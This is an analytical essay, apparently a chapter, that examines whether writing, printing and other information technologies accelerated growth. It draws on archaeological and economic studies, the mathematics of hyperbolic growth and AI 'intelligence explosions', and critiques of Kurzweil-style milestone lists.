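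Shin and colleagues suggest that poor record-keeping limits growth and that better record-keeping removes the limit. Their main graph cannot confirm this, because its horizontal axis is complexity, not time. It shows that large societies usually have good records, and that records improve mostly in the middle range of complexity. A society that crossed that range in a century would look the same on the graph as one that took a thousand years.

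Kohler and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, call the model tentative and its method "somewhat crude". They write that researchers could settle the matter by testing whether growth slows as a society approaches the limits of its record-keeping and speeds up just after each major improvement. As far as they knew in 2022, nobody had run this test. The archaeologist Laura Ellyson used the same data to test related predictions about what drives the number of levels in a society's hierarchy. Only the smallest societies clearly behaved as the model predicts.

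Even a positive result would not by itself show that humanity as a whole grew faster, because Seshat measures the size of individual states. A state can double its population by conquering a neighbour of equal size, which adds nobody to the world. Better records might only help the conqueror keep its gains. The model also doesn't cover industrial growth. In the review file from Nature Communications (2020), a reviewer asked whether the cycle might continue through the Industrial Revolution, and the researchers declined to speculate.

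### Large states without full writing

The Inca fit this model poorly. By 1500 their empire had passed the Information Threshold in overall complexity, yet its score for record-keeping relative to size was extremely low. It had no coins and no script that represented speech, and its officials kept records on sets of knotted cords called khipus. The archaeologist Steven Wernke argues that the database underrates these cords because its scoring is based on the assumption that real writing represents the sounds of a language. He thinks the Inca would fit the model better if they were scored fairly. That defence seems reasonable, but it changes the claim, because large states would then need some durable way to keep records, and writing would be only one of several.

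Societies could grow large without writing. Between 4100 and 3600 BC, people of the Tripolye culture in what are now Ukraine and Moldova built settlements of up to about 15,000 residents without writing or money. Gary Feinman and David Carballo compared population centres in Mexico and Central America between 1250 BC and AD 1520, and found no clear relationship between a society's size and whether it had writing. Writing was more closely associated with autocratic rule, according to the Field Museum's *Writing is not present in all "complex" societies* (2022). The Classic Maya had the most elaborate script but fairly small states, and they used much of their writing for messages between people of high rank. Some societies in the region gave up elaborate writing systems after developing them.

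Feinman partly accepts the model. He and Carballo identified four large increases in the size of Mesoamerican settlements or states, and each came after or at about the same time as new ways of communicating. In *Clarifying the complexities of communication across millennia in Mesoamerica* (2022), he says they found some support for growth in steps, but that size alone does not determine which recording methods people use.

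### Five thousand years of slow growth

Writing passes the existence test, because literate people devised scripts that were easier to learn. Like every other candidate before AI, it fails the autonomy test.

The case for writing is weakest on the acceleration test. World population has grown about a thousandfold in the past 10,000 years, according to *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*. That is roughly ten doublings, or one every thousand years on average, and the most recent ones took far less time. Anyone who dates the explosion to writing has to explain why it took so long to show, since about five thousand years passed between the first tablets at Uruk and the Industrial Revolution.

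One possible explanation is that hardly anyone could read. In early Mesopotamia, only officials around the ruler could read, and only scribes who had trained for years could write. Merchants and other people outside the elite took up writing only after about 2000 BC. Suppose that everyone would otherwise add equally to a society's knowledge, and that literacy doubles a person's contribution. If one person in a hundred can read, the society learns only 1% faster than if nobody can. If half can read, it learns 50% faster. The real effect was probably larger, since people who could not read still benefited from calendars and accounts that others kept. But with so few readers, writing could have been useful and still had little effect on how fast a society learned overall for a very long time.

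Classical Greece offers some support for this explanation. Goody thought its high literacy contributed to both its democracy and its prosperity. The historian Ian Morris puts more weight on the dense network of cities around Athens, which brought people and ideas together, and the two causes are hard to separate in a single case. The alphabet made it easier to learn to read, but each copy of a book still had to be written out by hand, so later copies were no cheaper than the first.

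## Did printing speed up growth, and how long did it take?

Movable type made every copy of a book after the first much cheaper. Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in Mainz, Germany, worked out how to cast metal letters that a printer could arrange into a page, print from hundreds of times, and then reuse for another page. Setting the type was slow, but each extra copy of the page then needed little more than paper, ink and a few moments at the press.

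The effects of printing are easier to test than those of writing. Historians know roughly when and where printing started and which cities had presses by 1500, so economists can compare those cities with similar ones that had none.

### More books at lower prices

A hard-working copyist produced two books in a little under a year, according to the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968). Early printed editions usually had 200 to 1,000 copies. One copyist would have needed nearly 250 years to produce an edition of 500.

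Book production was already growing before Gutenberg. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated that Western Europe's output of manuscripts and printed books grew by about 1% a year on average from the sixth century to the eighteenth, doubling about every seventy years. Monasteries created much of the early demand, and universities and lay readers took over later in the Middle Ages. According to a passage from the study quoted by Our World in Data, Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century. Fourteenth-century output therefore averaged less than 30,000 a year, and annual output rose at least a hundredfold in about two hundred years. That is growth of at least 2.3% a year, or a doubling every thirty years, so the growth rate of book production did rise.

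These figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* explains that the study counted manuscripts individually but printed books by edition. Turning editions into copies requires a guess about print runs, and *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* gives estimates for that century ranging from 8 million to more than 20 million copies.

Book prices fell fast at first. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) reports that they fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. In a later article for LSE Business Review, Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold put the fall at 2.4% a year for over a hundred years, or 1.7% after allowing for differences in content and physical quality. Over a century, those rates lower prices by about 91% and 82%. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in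 book production*, the early data are too sparse to be meaningful, so it is unclear whether prices were already falling before Gutenberg.

Other estimates show the fall in book prices ending sooner. Dittmar cites English data in which prices dropped by 75% between 1450 and 1530 and then settled at about a third of their old level until the late 1700s. In Dutch data, prices fell by two-thirds before 1500 and only halved again over the next three centuries. Printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. This looks more like one very large improvement followed by a long pause than like a feedback loop.

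### Identical copies and the growth of knowledge

Cheap books could still have helped people improve other things, including the way scholars worked. Eisenstein argued that the press let a scholar compare many texts without travelling. Medieval scholars had often spent their careers writing commentaries on a single book. Scholars who had more books could check one author against another and combine ideas from different fields. Printers reissued ancient maps alongside medieval ones that contradicted them, which encouraged readers to resolve the contradictions.

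Identical copies also made correction easier. A list of errors is useful only if every reader's copy has the same mistakes on the same pages, so a medieval scholar could not publish one as Erasmus could. Eisenstein granted that early editions varied more than modern ones, but she thought the ability to publish such lists was new. In a passage from her 1979 book, reproduced in Working Library's *Typographical fixity*, she argued that sixteenth-century scholars first recovered ancient achievements and then quickly surpassed them. Their own work stayed in print, so later generations could build on it instead of searching for scattered fragments. She called this permanence "typographical fixity".

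Printers were among the first readers of their own products. They compiled dictionaries and indexes, and competition for buyers led them to adopt title pages, running heads and cross-references. Eisenstein suspected that this "feedback" helps explain why the industry modernised so quickly.

The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin pointed out that early printers mostly reproduced old texts, and concluded that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories. Eisenstein replied that new theories might have come from reading more old texts side by side. But she acknowledged that presses also multiplied nonsense. A collection of mystical writings wrongly attributed to an ancient Egyptian sage went through fifteen editions before 1500. Her argument is plausible, but the effect is hard to measure. Eisenstein acknowledges in *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe* that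 estimating how many more books people produced does not show how those books changed their thinking.

The historian Adrian Johns rejects the idea that the press itself made texts reliable. In *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, he explains that early printers were craftsmen who felt free to alter an author's words, and that piracy made any book difficult to trust. By about 1525, other printers were producing unauthorised versions of Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers. In a review titled *Adrian Johns, The Nature of the Book*, Whitaker describes how rogue publishers copied Galileo's moon diagrams so carelessly that reliable editions became very hard to find. Isaac Newton's *Principia* appeared in a good edition largely because Newton's side kept watch over a printer who cared more about pirated almanacs and pornography. Johns argues that a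 text becomes fixed when people agree on which version to trust and find ways to enforce that agreement. Government licensing and later copyright served this purpose.

Johns also says that printing made unprecedented progress in knowledge possible, so the disagreement is narrower than it may appear. A press could produce 500 nearly identical copies, but a reader in another country still needed a way to tell whether they came from the author or from a pirate. If safeguards against piracy took generations to develop, part of the benefit of printing would have arrived long after the press. England ended licensing only in 1695 and introduced copyright some years later.

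### Cities with presses and cities without

Dittmar tested printing's economic effect by comparing cities. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 of the 1,811 cities in his main count. He used population as a sign of prosperity because almost no city has good income records. More people died in cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who usually came for work and higher wages.

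Dittmar finds that cities with early presses grew 20 percentage points more than other cities between 1500 and 1600. The gap is about the same after he adjusts for size, ports, navigable rivers, universities, political capitals and the protection of property. The same cities had not grown significantly faster in the century before.

Printers may still have picked cities that were about to flourish. To account for this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz. Type metal was a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and printers kept the recipe secret. Most of the men who set up presses before 1500 had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press early, whatever its prospects. Dittmar found that cities near Mainz were not significantly larger in 1500, had been no more likely to have a university in 1450, and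 had grown no faster in the fifteenth century, but they grew faster in the sixteenth. If distance from Mainz affected growth only by making an early press less likely, the extra growth of nearby cities can be used to estimate how much the presses contributed.

This method gives a much larger effect, 78 percentage points over the century. The estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 point to more than 200, so it is better evidence that presses helped than of the size of their effect. Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, where Luther began the Reformation, and found no significant effect for any.

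The advantage grew more slowly after 1600. By 1800, the unadjusted gap between the two groups was only 7 percentage points, but this understates the effect of printing because printers favoured large cities, which tended to grow slowly. After adjustment, printing cities were about 35% larger by 1800 than they would otherwise have been, though well over half of that lead dated from before 1600. In the cities with complete records, the advantage in each century after 1600 was too small to distinguish from chance. Presses seem to have given cities a strong boost for a century and a lasting lead, but it is not clear that they permanently raised growth rates.

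Most of the effect came from ports. Among the 202 cities with complete records, only sixteen ports had early presses, but Dittmar's estimate implies that a press made a port about four times as large by 1600 as it would have been without one. In inland cities the effect was small and not significant. Dittmar argues that printing spread skills that merchants could use. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade. A printed description of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494, and printers had issued hundreds of merchants' manuals by 1550. These books made people better at calculating and keeping track of money, but they did not contribute to science.

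### Why national figures show nothing

Economists have found no effect of the printing press in national figures for productivity or income per person. Gregory Clark called the overall effect "unmeasurably small", because the book trade was a tiny part of the economy and even a huge fall in its prices saved people little. Dittmar objects that this calculation counts only the savings on books. A merchant who learns from a printed manual how to calculate interest may gain far more than the manual cost, and so may the people who trade with him.

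He thinks these wider benefits stayed close to the presses because books were heavy, fragile and expensive to move. Insuring and transporting 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. Printers' workshops also brought scholars, merchants and mechanics together in person, which helped only people in town.

Even a large local effect can be hard to see in a national total. Suppose one person in ten lives in a city, and cities with early presses contain 58% of those people, as they did in Dittmar's data. If those cities grow by an extra 20% over a century, the national total rises by about 1.2%, or roughly 0.01% a year. No sixteenth-century records are precise enough to show a change of that size.

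The national gain was probably smaller still, because a villager who moved to a port added to the port's population but not to the country's. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for 18% to 68% of European city growth from 1500 to 1600, assuming that presses did not slow growth in cities without them. His evidence for that assumption covers other cities but not the countryside the migrants left.

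War may have cancelled some of printing's benefit to growth. Dutch cities with presses grew more slowly than other Dutch cities, and German cities with presses led other German cities by only 4 points in the sixteenth century. Both countries suffered wars of religion. The presses that printed arithmetic textbooks also printed propaganda, and historians think the Reformation could not have spread as it did without printing.

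### Competition and the rewards of scholarship

Dittmar's comparison treats every press alike, whether it printed arithmetic or sermons. In a later paper, *New media and competition*, he and Seabold looked at what printers produced between 1454 and 1600. They report that cities that printed more books on business education grew faster. When one more printing firm entered a city, book prices there fell by 25%. Cities whose printers faced more competition before Luther's protest in 1517 printed more Protestant material afterwards and were more likely to commit themselves by law to public education.

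Lively cities might have attracted both competing printers and new ideas, so Dittmar and Seabold also used the deaths of printers, which changed the amount of competition for reasons unrelated to local demand. They found the same relationships. Dittmar's team set out to identify every German-language printer working in sixteenth-century central Europe, according to *Printing money*, an account of his research from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

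Dittmar and Seabold's evidence on universities comes closest to showing a feedback loop. Before printing, the typical professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled worker, although a few highly paid professors pulled the average well above that. Professors' salaries rose sharply after presses spread in the 1460s and 1470s. The largest increases went to teachers of anatomy, astronomy, medicine and natural philosophy, and such subjects made up a growing share of university courses. Dittmar and Seabold think printing gave scholars a larger market for their ideas and new ways to make a reputation. Better pay would attract more people to science, and some of them would write books that helped the next generation of scientists.

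That would be an improvement in the means of producing knowledge. But the salary figures show only that pay rose after printing arrived, when much else was also changing in Renaissance Italy. They also don't show how much more the better-paid professors discovered.

### Printing in East Asia

Printing was not enough to start an explosion in China, which had it long before Gutenberg. Chinese printers carved whole pages into wooden blocks, and the oldest surviving printed book with a date is a Buddhist scripture from 868. In the 1040s an artisan named Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. Korean printers used metal type by 1377, more than seventy years before Gutenberg. China's economy expanded greatly under the Song dynasty (960–1279), as printing spread, but the expansion did not lead to lasting growth in output per person.

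One explanation is the script. Movable type saved less work in China, where a printer needed thousands of characters, than in Europe, where a printer needed perhaps a hundred different letters and signs. But the script is a better explanation for Chinese printers' preference for woodblocks than for the missing growth, because woodblocks were a good technology too. A publisher could store the blocks and print another batch whenever buyers appeared, without having to guess demand.

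Other explanations concern who printed and why. The Korean court controlled much of the country's metal type and usually printed small editions. In China, the civil service examinations encouraged talented readers to study an established set of classics. But commercial publishers in the town of Jianyang also sold books for centuries, so state control in Asia and competition in Europe cannot fully explain the difference. Historians also point to China's distance from cheap coal, its political unity and its lack of scientific societies like those of seventeenth-century Europe. Comparing two regions cannot show which of these many differences mattered. Printing may have contributed to Europe's later growth, but it cannot have been sufficient, because China printed books for many centuries without entering sustained growth.

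### Fourteen generations

Printing passes the existence test. Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia* (1540) contains the earliest known published instructions for casting type, so by then people could learn from a printed book how to print more books. Like writing, printing fails the autonomy test.

Whether printing sped up growth depends on what one measures. Book production grew faster after 1450 than before, and cities with presses grew faster for about a century. But no one can trace a rise in output per person across Europe as a whole to printing.

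British output per person clearly began to rise around 1800, about 350 years, or fourteen 25-year generations, after Gutenberg's first press. Some economists date the first growth in English productivity to about 1600, which would shorten the delay to six generations. Even with the longer delay, printing could have made a real contribution to growth, because each round of feedback took a generation. People learned from books, made discoveries and wrote them down, but their successors had to start learning again as children. If each generation became 5% better at producing knowledge than the one before, that ability would take about fourteen generations, or 350 years, to double. If a generation took six months instead, it would double in seven years.

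But a long delay also weakens the case for printing as the cause. In those 350 years, Europeans established ocean trade, founded scientific societies, built stronger states and began to burn coal on a large scale. Anyone who credits printing with the Industrial Revolution has to show that printing caused these developments or mattered more than they did. Dittmar could isolate printing's effect because some cities had presses and others did not. By the eighteenth century, printing had spread across Europe, so that comparison was no longer possible.

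A lack of visible growth soon after a new information technology appears is only weak evidence that the technology doesn't speed up growth, as economists also found with computers before the mid-1990s. Suppose printing permanently raised annual growth in output per person from 0.10% to 0.15%. The doubling time would fall from about 690 years to 460, but output would be only 5% higher after a century than it would have been otherwise, and 16% higher after three centuries. Estimates of output in 1550 are too uncertain to reveal a 5% difference, and a 16% gain by 1750 could have many other causes.

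## Can the shape of a growth curve show where an explosion began?

Economists could measure the effect of printing only for the period when some cities had presses and others did not. For longer periods, and for the world as a whole, they could instead plot one quantity over thousands of years and look for the point where the curve turns upward. Most growth curves seem to have such a point, but its position on exponential and hyperbolic curves depends on the scale of the graph.

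### Why a smooth curve has no starting point

Suppose a quantity doubles every ten years, and someone plots it from 1800 to 1900 with the final value at the top of the graph. The curve reaches half its full height in 1890, a quarter in 1880 and an eighth in 1870, so it looks nearly flat until about 1860 and then rises steeply. Someone who plots the same quantity from 1900 to 2000 gets an identical curve with the take-off a century later, and at this scale the rise before 1900 is too small to see. Both would say that the explosion began about forty years before their graph ends. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, both would get a straight line with no bend.

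In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing a growth curve in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was about to happen. People at any other point on the curve could have concluded the same, so Kelly calls the singularity a mirage that moves along with us. The inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that equal doublings can have very unequal consequences. When the internet grew from 10 million computers to 20, 40 and 80 million, the curve looked the same as before, but the effects on the world were much larger. That is a fair point, but it means that the date when the internet began to matter has to come from what people did with it, because nobody could read that date off the curve.

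A hyperbola's growth rate keeps rising, but its shape doesn't show where an explosion began, because each doubling uses up the same share of the time left before the singularity. Suppose a quantity of size *y* has a growth rate of *s* × *y*^*B*, where *s* is a constant and *B*, the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. The time left before the singularity is then 1 / (*B* × growth rate). Doubling *y* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B* and divides the time left by the same factor, so each doubling uses up a share of the remaining time equal to 1 − 2^(−*B*), whatever the size or the date. That share is half if *B* is 1, and about 32% if *B* is 0.55, the value in one estimate for world output since 10,000 BC.

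| Time left before the singularity | Next doubling if *B* = 1 | Next doubling if *B* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 5,000 years | About 3,200 years |
| 100 years | 50 years | About 32 years |

If *B* is 1, then 10,000 years before the singularity, the last two doublings took 20,000 and 10,000 years, and the next will take 5,000. At 100 years before, they took 200 and 100 years, and the next will take 50. People at either date would find that growth was faster than ever and had sped up only recently. A hyperbola passes the acceleration test at every date, so the test can't identify a starting point. The curve's only special date is the singularity at its end.

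An explosion therefore starts only when the mechanism or one of the parameters changes. Suppose *B* is 1, there are 10,000 years left, and an invention suddenly doubles *s*. The growth rate jumps from 0.01% to 0.02% a year, and the time left falls to 5,000 years. A rise in *B* from zero to a positive number would be an even clearer start, because exponential growth would become hyperbolic. But few historical records are precise enough to show such a break. A new mechanism can also gradually replace an old one, so a smooth curve does not prove that growth had the same cause throughout.

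### Does faster-than-exponential growth always reach infinity?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out which kinds of feedback lead to a singularity. He is writing about recursive self-improvement in AI, but the mathematics applies to any quantity that feeds its own growth. He starts from a common equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

*A* is a measure of capability, dA/dt is its gain per unit of time, *k* is a constant, and *r* shows how strongly the gain depends on the capability already reached. In the notation used above, *r* is 1 + *B*. If *r* is 0, *A* grows in a straight line. If *r* is 1/2, it grows as the square of time, and if *r* is 1, it grows exponentially. If *r* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Several recent models of growth with AI labour use this equation, and in all of them any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity.

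Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of formula. If the gain per unit of time is some other function *f*(*A*), a small increase d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ gives the total time to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, there is a singularity at that date. Otherwise, *A* may grow very fast but is finite at every date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the same test, known as the Osgood condition.

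With *f*(*A*) = *A*², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total time for endless doublings is finite. With *f*(*A*) = *A*, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time, so the total grows without limit.

A growth rate of *A* log *A* lies between these two cases. Starting from 2, the successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. They keep getting shorter, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. *A* squares itself every 0.69 units, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It eventually grows faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks such growth is possible in practice. For example, *A* might be the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's contribution might rise with the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another.

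Raising the logarithm to any power above 1, even 1.001, makes the total time finite and brings the singularity back. No realistic measurement could tell the two cases apart over a limited range. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from a finite stretch of data without strong assumptions about the formula. For example, if a capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²). That formula has no singularity, though many people would suspect a hyperbola from the first three months.

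The shape of a curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Because the Elo scale is logarithmic, the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. This is a further reason to measure population or economic output, which have natural units, instead of intelligence.

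### Why generation time matters

Equations of this kind treat feedback as continuous, but real feedback comes in rounds. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap. A round of AI development can take months or years, and Ord shows that a singularity depends on how long each round takes.

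If every round takes a year, there can be no singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each round adds *A*² to *A*, which would give a hyperbola if the process were continuous. Starting from 1, the yearly values are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. *A* grows extremely fast but is still finite in every year. The same holds if the length of a round varies but never falls below some minimum, even a second.

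A singularity requires *A* to grow without limit and the generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. Ord calls the second requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, in years, meet it because they add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. If the condition is met, a gain in *A* of just 1 per generation is enough for a singularity, but otherwise no gain per generation is large enough.

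Doubling times can hide the difference between a larger gain per round and a shorter generation time. A loop that doubles *A* every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. If the gain per round keeps rising, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without a singularity, while the generation time stays constant.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times in AI can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that alone would probably bring only limited gains. He describes a plausible course in which progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. Growth becomes superexponential as AI shortens the generation time, then exponential again, at a much faster rate, once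 that time can fall no further. Eventually it levels off. On this account, the explosion starts when the generation time begins to fall, which people could observe directly. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

AI could also speed up research without changing the shape of the curve. If it suddenly made progress ten times faster, the change would be easy to date and, as Ord says, could still be dangerous.

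The same reasoning implies a limit on explosions that depend on people. If each round of feedback needs a new generation of learners, it takes about 25 years. On a hyperbola with *B* = 1, doublings take less than 25 years once fewer than 50 years remain; with *B* = 0.55, they do so once fewer than about 80 years remain. Growth would probably fall behind the hyperbola around then, because learners could no longer keep up. Adults also learn from one another, so the real feedback loop may be shorter, but it cannot shrink to zero while people are part of it.

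### Writing, printing and computing on one line

Some writers list history's most important turning points and measure the gaps between them, which avoids having to choose a quantity. The best-known example is a graph called "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and its vertical axis shows the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, events from the distant past to the computer age fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil took this as evidence of exponential acceleration and put the singularity at 2045.

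Kurzweil used a list by the physicist Theodore Modis for one version. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) gives all 28 of Modis's milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Each date is an average for a cluster of events, so some events are misdated. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, for instance, appears at 54.6 million years ago, more than ten million years too late. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", beginning with the origin of life.

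In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. He finds a major development 512 lifetimes before that date, when modern humans began to spread from Africa, and others at 256, 128, 64 and so on, halving each time. He allows an error of about 10% for each date.

| Turning point | Modis | Panov | Schmidhuber |
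|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | About 2900 BC, with the wheel and the first empires | 4000–3000 BC, with the first states | About 3080 BC |
| Printing in Europe | About 1460, with the Renaissance and the scientific method | 1450–1550, with early manufacturing | About 1400 |
| Steam power | About 1775 | 1830–1840 | About 1720 |
| Computing | 1950 (transistor) and 1995 (internet) | 1950 | 1960 (first commercial computers) and 2000 (personal computers and the Web) |

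Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the two longer lists and turned each gap between turning points into a rate, so a gap of 100 years becomes one turning point per century. The rate in year *t* is close to 2.054 / (2029 − *t*) for Modis's list and 1.886 / (2027 − *t*) for Panov's. Each formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation. The curve is a hyperbola, so Kurzweil was wrong to call it exponential. The formula for Modis's list gives roughly one turning point per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829.

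If the pattern is real, none of writing, printing or computing started the acceleration, since each arrived about when the earlier trend would have predicted. The same formula fits the spacing of events billions of years ago, before animals existed. Whatever it describes began long before anything we would call intelligence, so the formula cannot show where an intelligence explosion began.

### Do the lists measure history or memory?

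People remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends came from joining up an arbitrary selection of milestones. Schmidhuber raised the problem with his own list, suggesting that people and history books perhaps give about as much space to the last lifetime as to the two before it, or to the four before those. Important events would then always seem to come faster towards the present. He imagines a historian in 1525 who notes that Europeans began printing around 1444, reached America 48 years later, and saw the Reformation begin 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge on 1540.

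In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) recalls being told that he should have listed Facebook as a milestone, and wonders whether people in a thousand years will have heard of it or the internet. He grants that fading memory could by itself produce the pattern, but he thinks it doesn't affect the very greatest milestones. His results depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and people are unlikely to have forgotten any others of that importance from the same period.

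This addresses the concern that old events are missing, but the list may also include too many recent ones. Modis's latest list has the transistor and nuclear energy around 1951, the internet in 1995 and AI in 2023. A historian in the year 3000 might treat the transistor, the internet and AI as one event, the invention of computing. That would remove the two shortest gaps on the list, which are 44 and 28 years.

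The way Kurzweil draws his graph adds to the problem. The gap between one event and the next can never be longer than the time from the first event to the present, because the next event has already happened. On a short list that covers a very long period, most gaps will also be a large share of the time from the event to the present, so the points fall just below a diagonal line whatever the events are.

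Suppose something equally important has happened every five years for the past 100,000 years. There has been no acceleration, so plotting the gaps between all the events would give a flat line at five years. Now suppose a writer keeps at most two events from between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, at most two from between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, and so on. The shortened list, ending with an event five years ago, might look like this.

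| Years before the present | Gap to the next event on the list | Gap as a share of the time before the present |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 50,000 years | 63% |
| 30,000 | 21,000 years | 70% |
| 9,000 | 5,000 years | 56% |
| 4,000 | 3,300 years | 83% |
| 700 | 400 years | 57% |
| 300 | 240 years | 80% |
| 60 | 40 years | 67% |
| 20 | 15 years | 75% |

On logarithmic scales, a straight line accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the gaps between these milestones. All of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of which milestones to include. In Kurzweil's version, Modis's milestones run from 10 billion years ago to five years ago, with about three for each power of ten, so we should expect a close fit whether or not history sped up.

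In the Washington Monthly (2005), Kevin Drum noticed another oddity in Kurzweil's graph, which stopped some decades before the present. When Drum extended the line, the singularity seemed to be due immediately instead of in forty years. Kurzweil called the extension invalid because a straight line can be extended only when the time axis is linear. He is right, but for the same reason his graph cannot support a forecast of 2045.

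### Two independent lists with almost the same curve

Korotayev himself had serious doubts about such lists, but he was persuaded because Modis and Panov had worked independently. Modis relied on Western sources in English, Panov mainly on Russian ones, and they had no source in common. They chose quite different events for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Neither had tried to fit the formula that Korotayev used, yet their lists gave singularities only two years apart.

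This makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one person's taste. But Modis and Panov both chose a small number of events from billions of years, and both were writing around 2000, so they would share any tendency to remember recent events in more detail. Their fitted dates also had to fall fairly close to the present. Under Korotayev's formulas, the time from each turning point to the fitted date is about twice the gap before the next turning point, and the latest gaps were only about 40 or 50 years long. If two lists of different events produce the same curve, the spacing may well reflect how people make lists.

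Korotayev also cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, which suggest that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and that the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. Korotayev takes this as a sign that population growth and the turning points belong to one process. However, if population follows a hyperbola with *B* = 1, it triples whenever the time left falls to a third. Any list whose gaps shrink in proportion to the time left would therefore show the same match, including the made-up one.

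Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, also object to treating the population and milestone patterns as one. The hyperbola describes the total number of people but only the rate of new milestones, whose total rises much more slowly. They reproduce both patterns with models in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones, but they use a different model for each. A similar model fits American patents, whose number has grown only exponentially for more than a century. The idea that inventions build on one another is therefore compatible with several kinds of curve.

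They add that real inventions and births come one at a time, and that the step-by-step versions of their models have no singularity, which agrees with Ord's result. Estimated dates also depend heavily on where the data stop. An estimate from data up to AD 800 would have put the singularity about 300 years away, while one from data up to 1800 would have put it about 30 years away.

Few people who study these lists expect change to become infinitely fast. Korotayev takes the late-2020s date as a sign that acceleration must give way to a slowdown, which he thinks had already begun by the 1970s. Modis fits the milestones since the domestication of fire with a bell-shaped curve that peaks about now. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important and that a shorter gap means a larger increase in complexity. His curve puts the next comparable milestone around 2050, so the next gap would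 be about as long as the last one, and later gaps would be longer. The curve fits his 13 usable points well, but a hyperbola, which implies continued acceleration, fits a similar list just as well. He earlier forecast that AI would arrive by 2033 and now dates its arrival to 2023, so the latest completed gap was still shorter than the one before it.

Lists from earlier centuries would be a better test. If the acceleration is real, an old list should point to roughly the same date as a modern one. If the acceleration is an effect of memory, the date should fall soon after the list was made. Korotayev mentions one early attempt by the American historian Henry Adams, whose two calculations in 1909 gave 1921 and 2025.

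## Do population and output since 10,000 BCE follow one accelerating curve?

Population and output are a better test of whether history has sped up than a list of turning points, because measuring them doesn't require deciding which events matter. Several researchers have fitted hyperbolas to estimates of population or output, and the fits look close enough to treat the past twelve thousand years as a single process. On that view, growth was already speeding up before anyone could write, so neither writing nor any later invention started the acceleration.

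### The doomsday equation

The best-known fit is from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). *Doomsday* argued that a population of creatures that communicate may grow faster as its numbers rise. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and their numbers level off. But people can form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is more versatile, so it may protect its members better and improve their living conditions.

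They therefore let the growth rate increase with the number of people, *N*:

growth rate of N = a₀ × N^(1/k)

Here *a₀* and *k* are constants, and 1/*k* is the scale effect, *B*. The solution is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a date *t₀*:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

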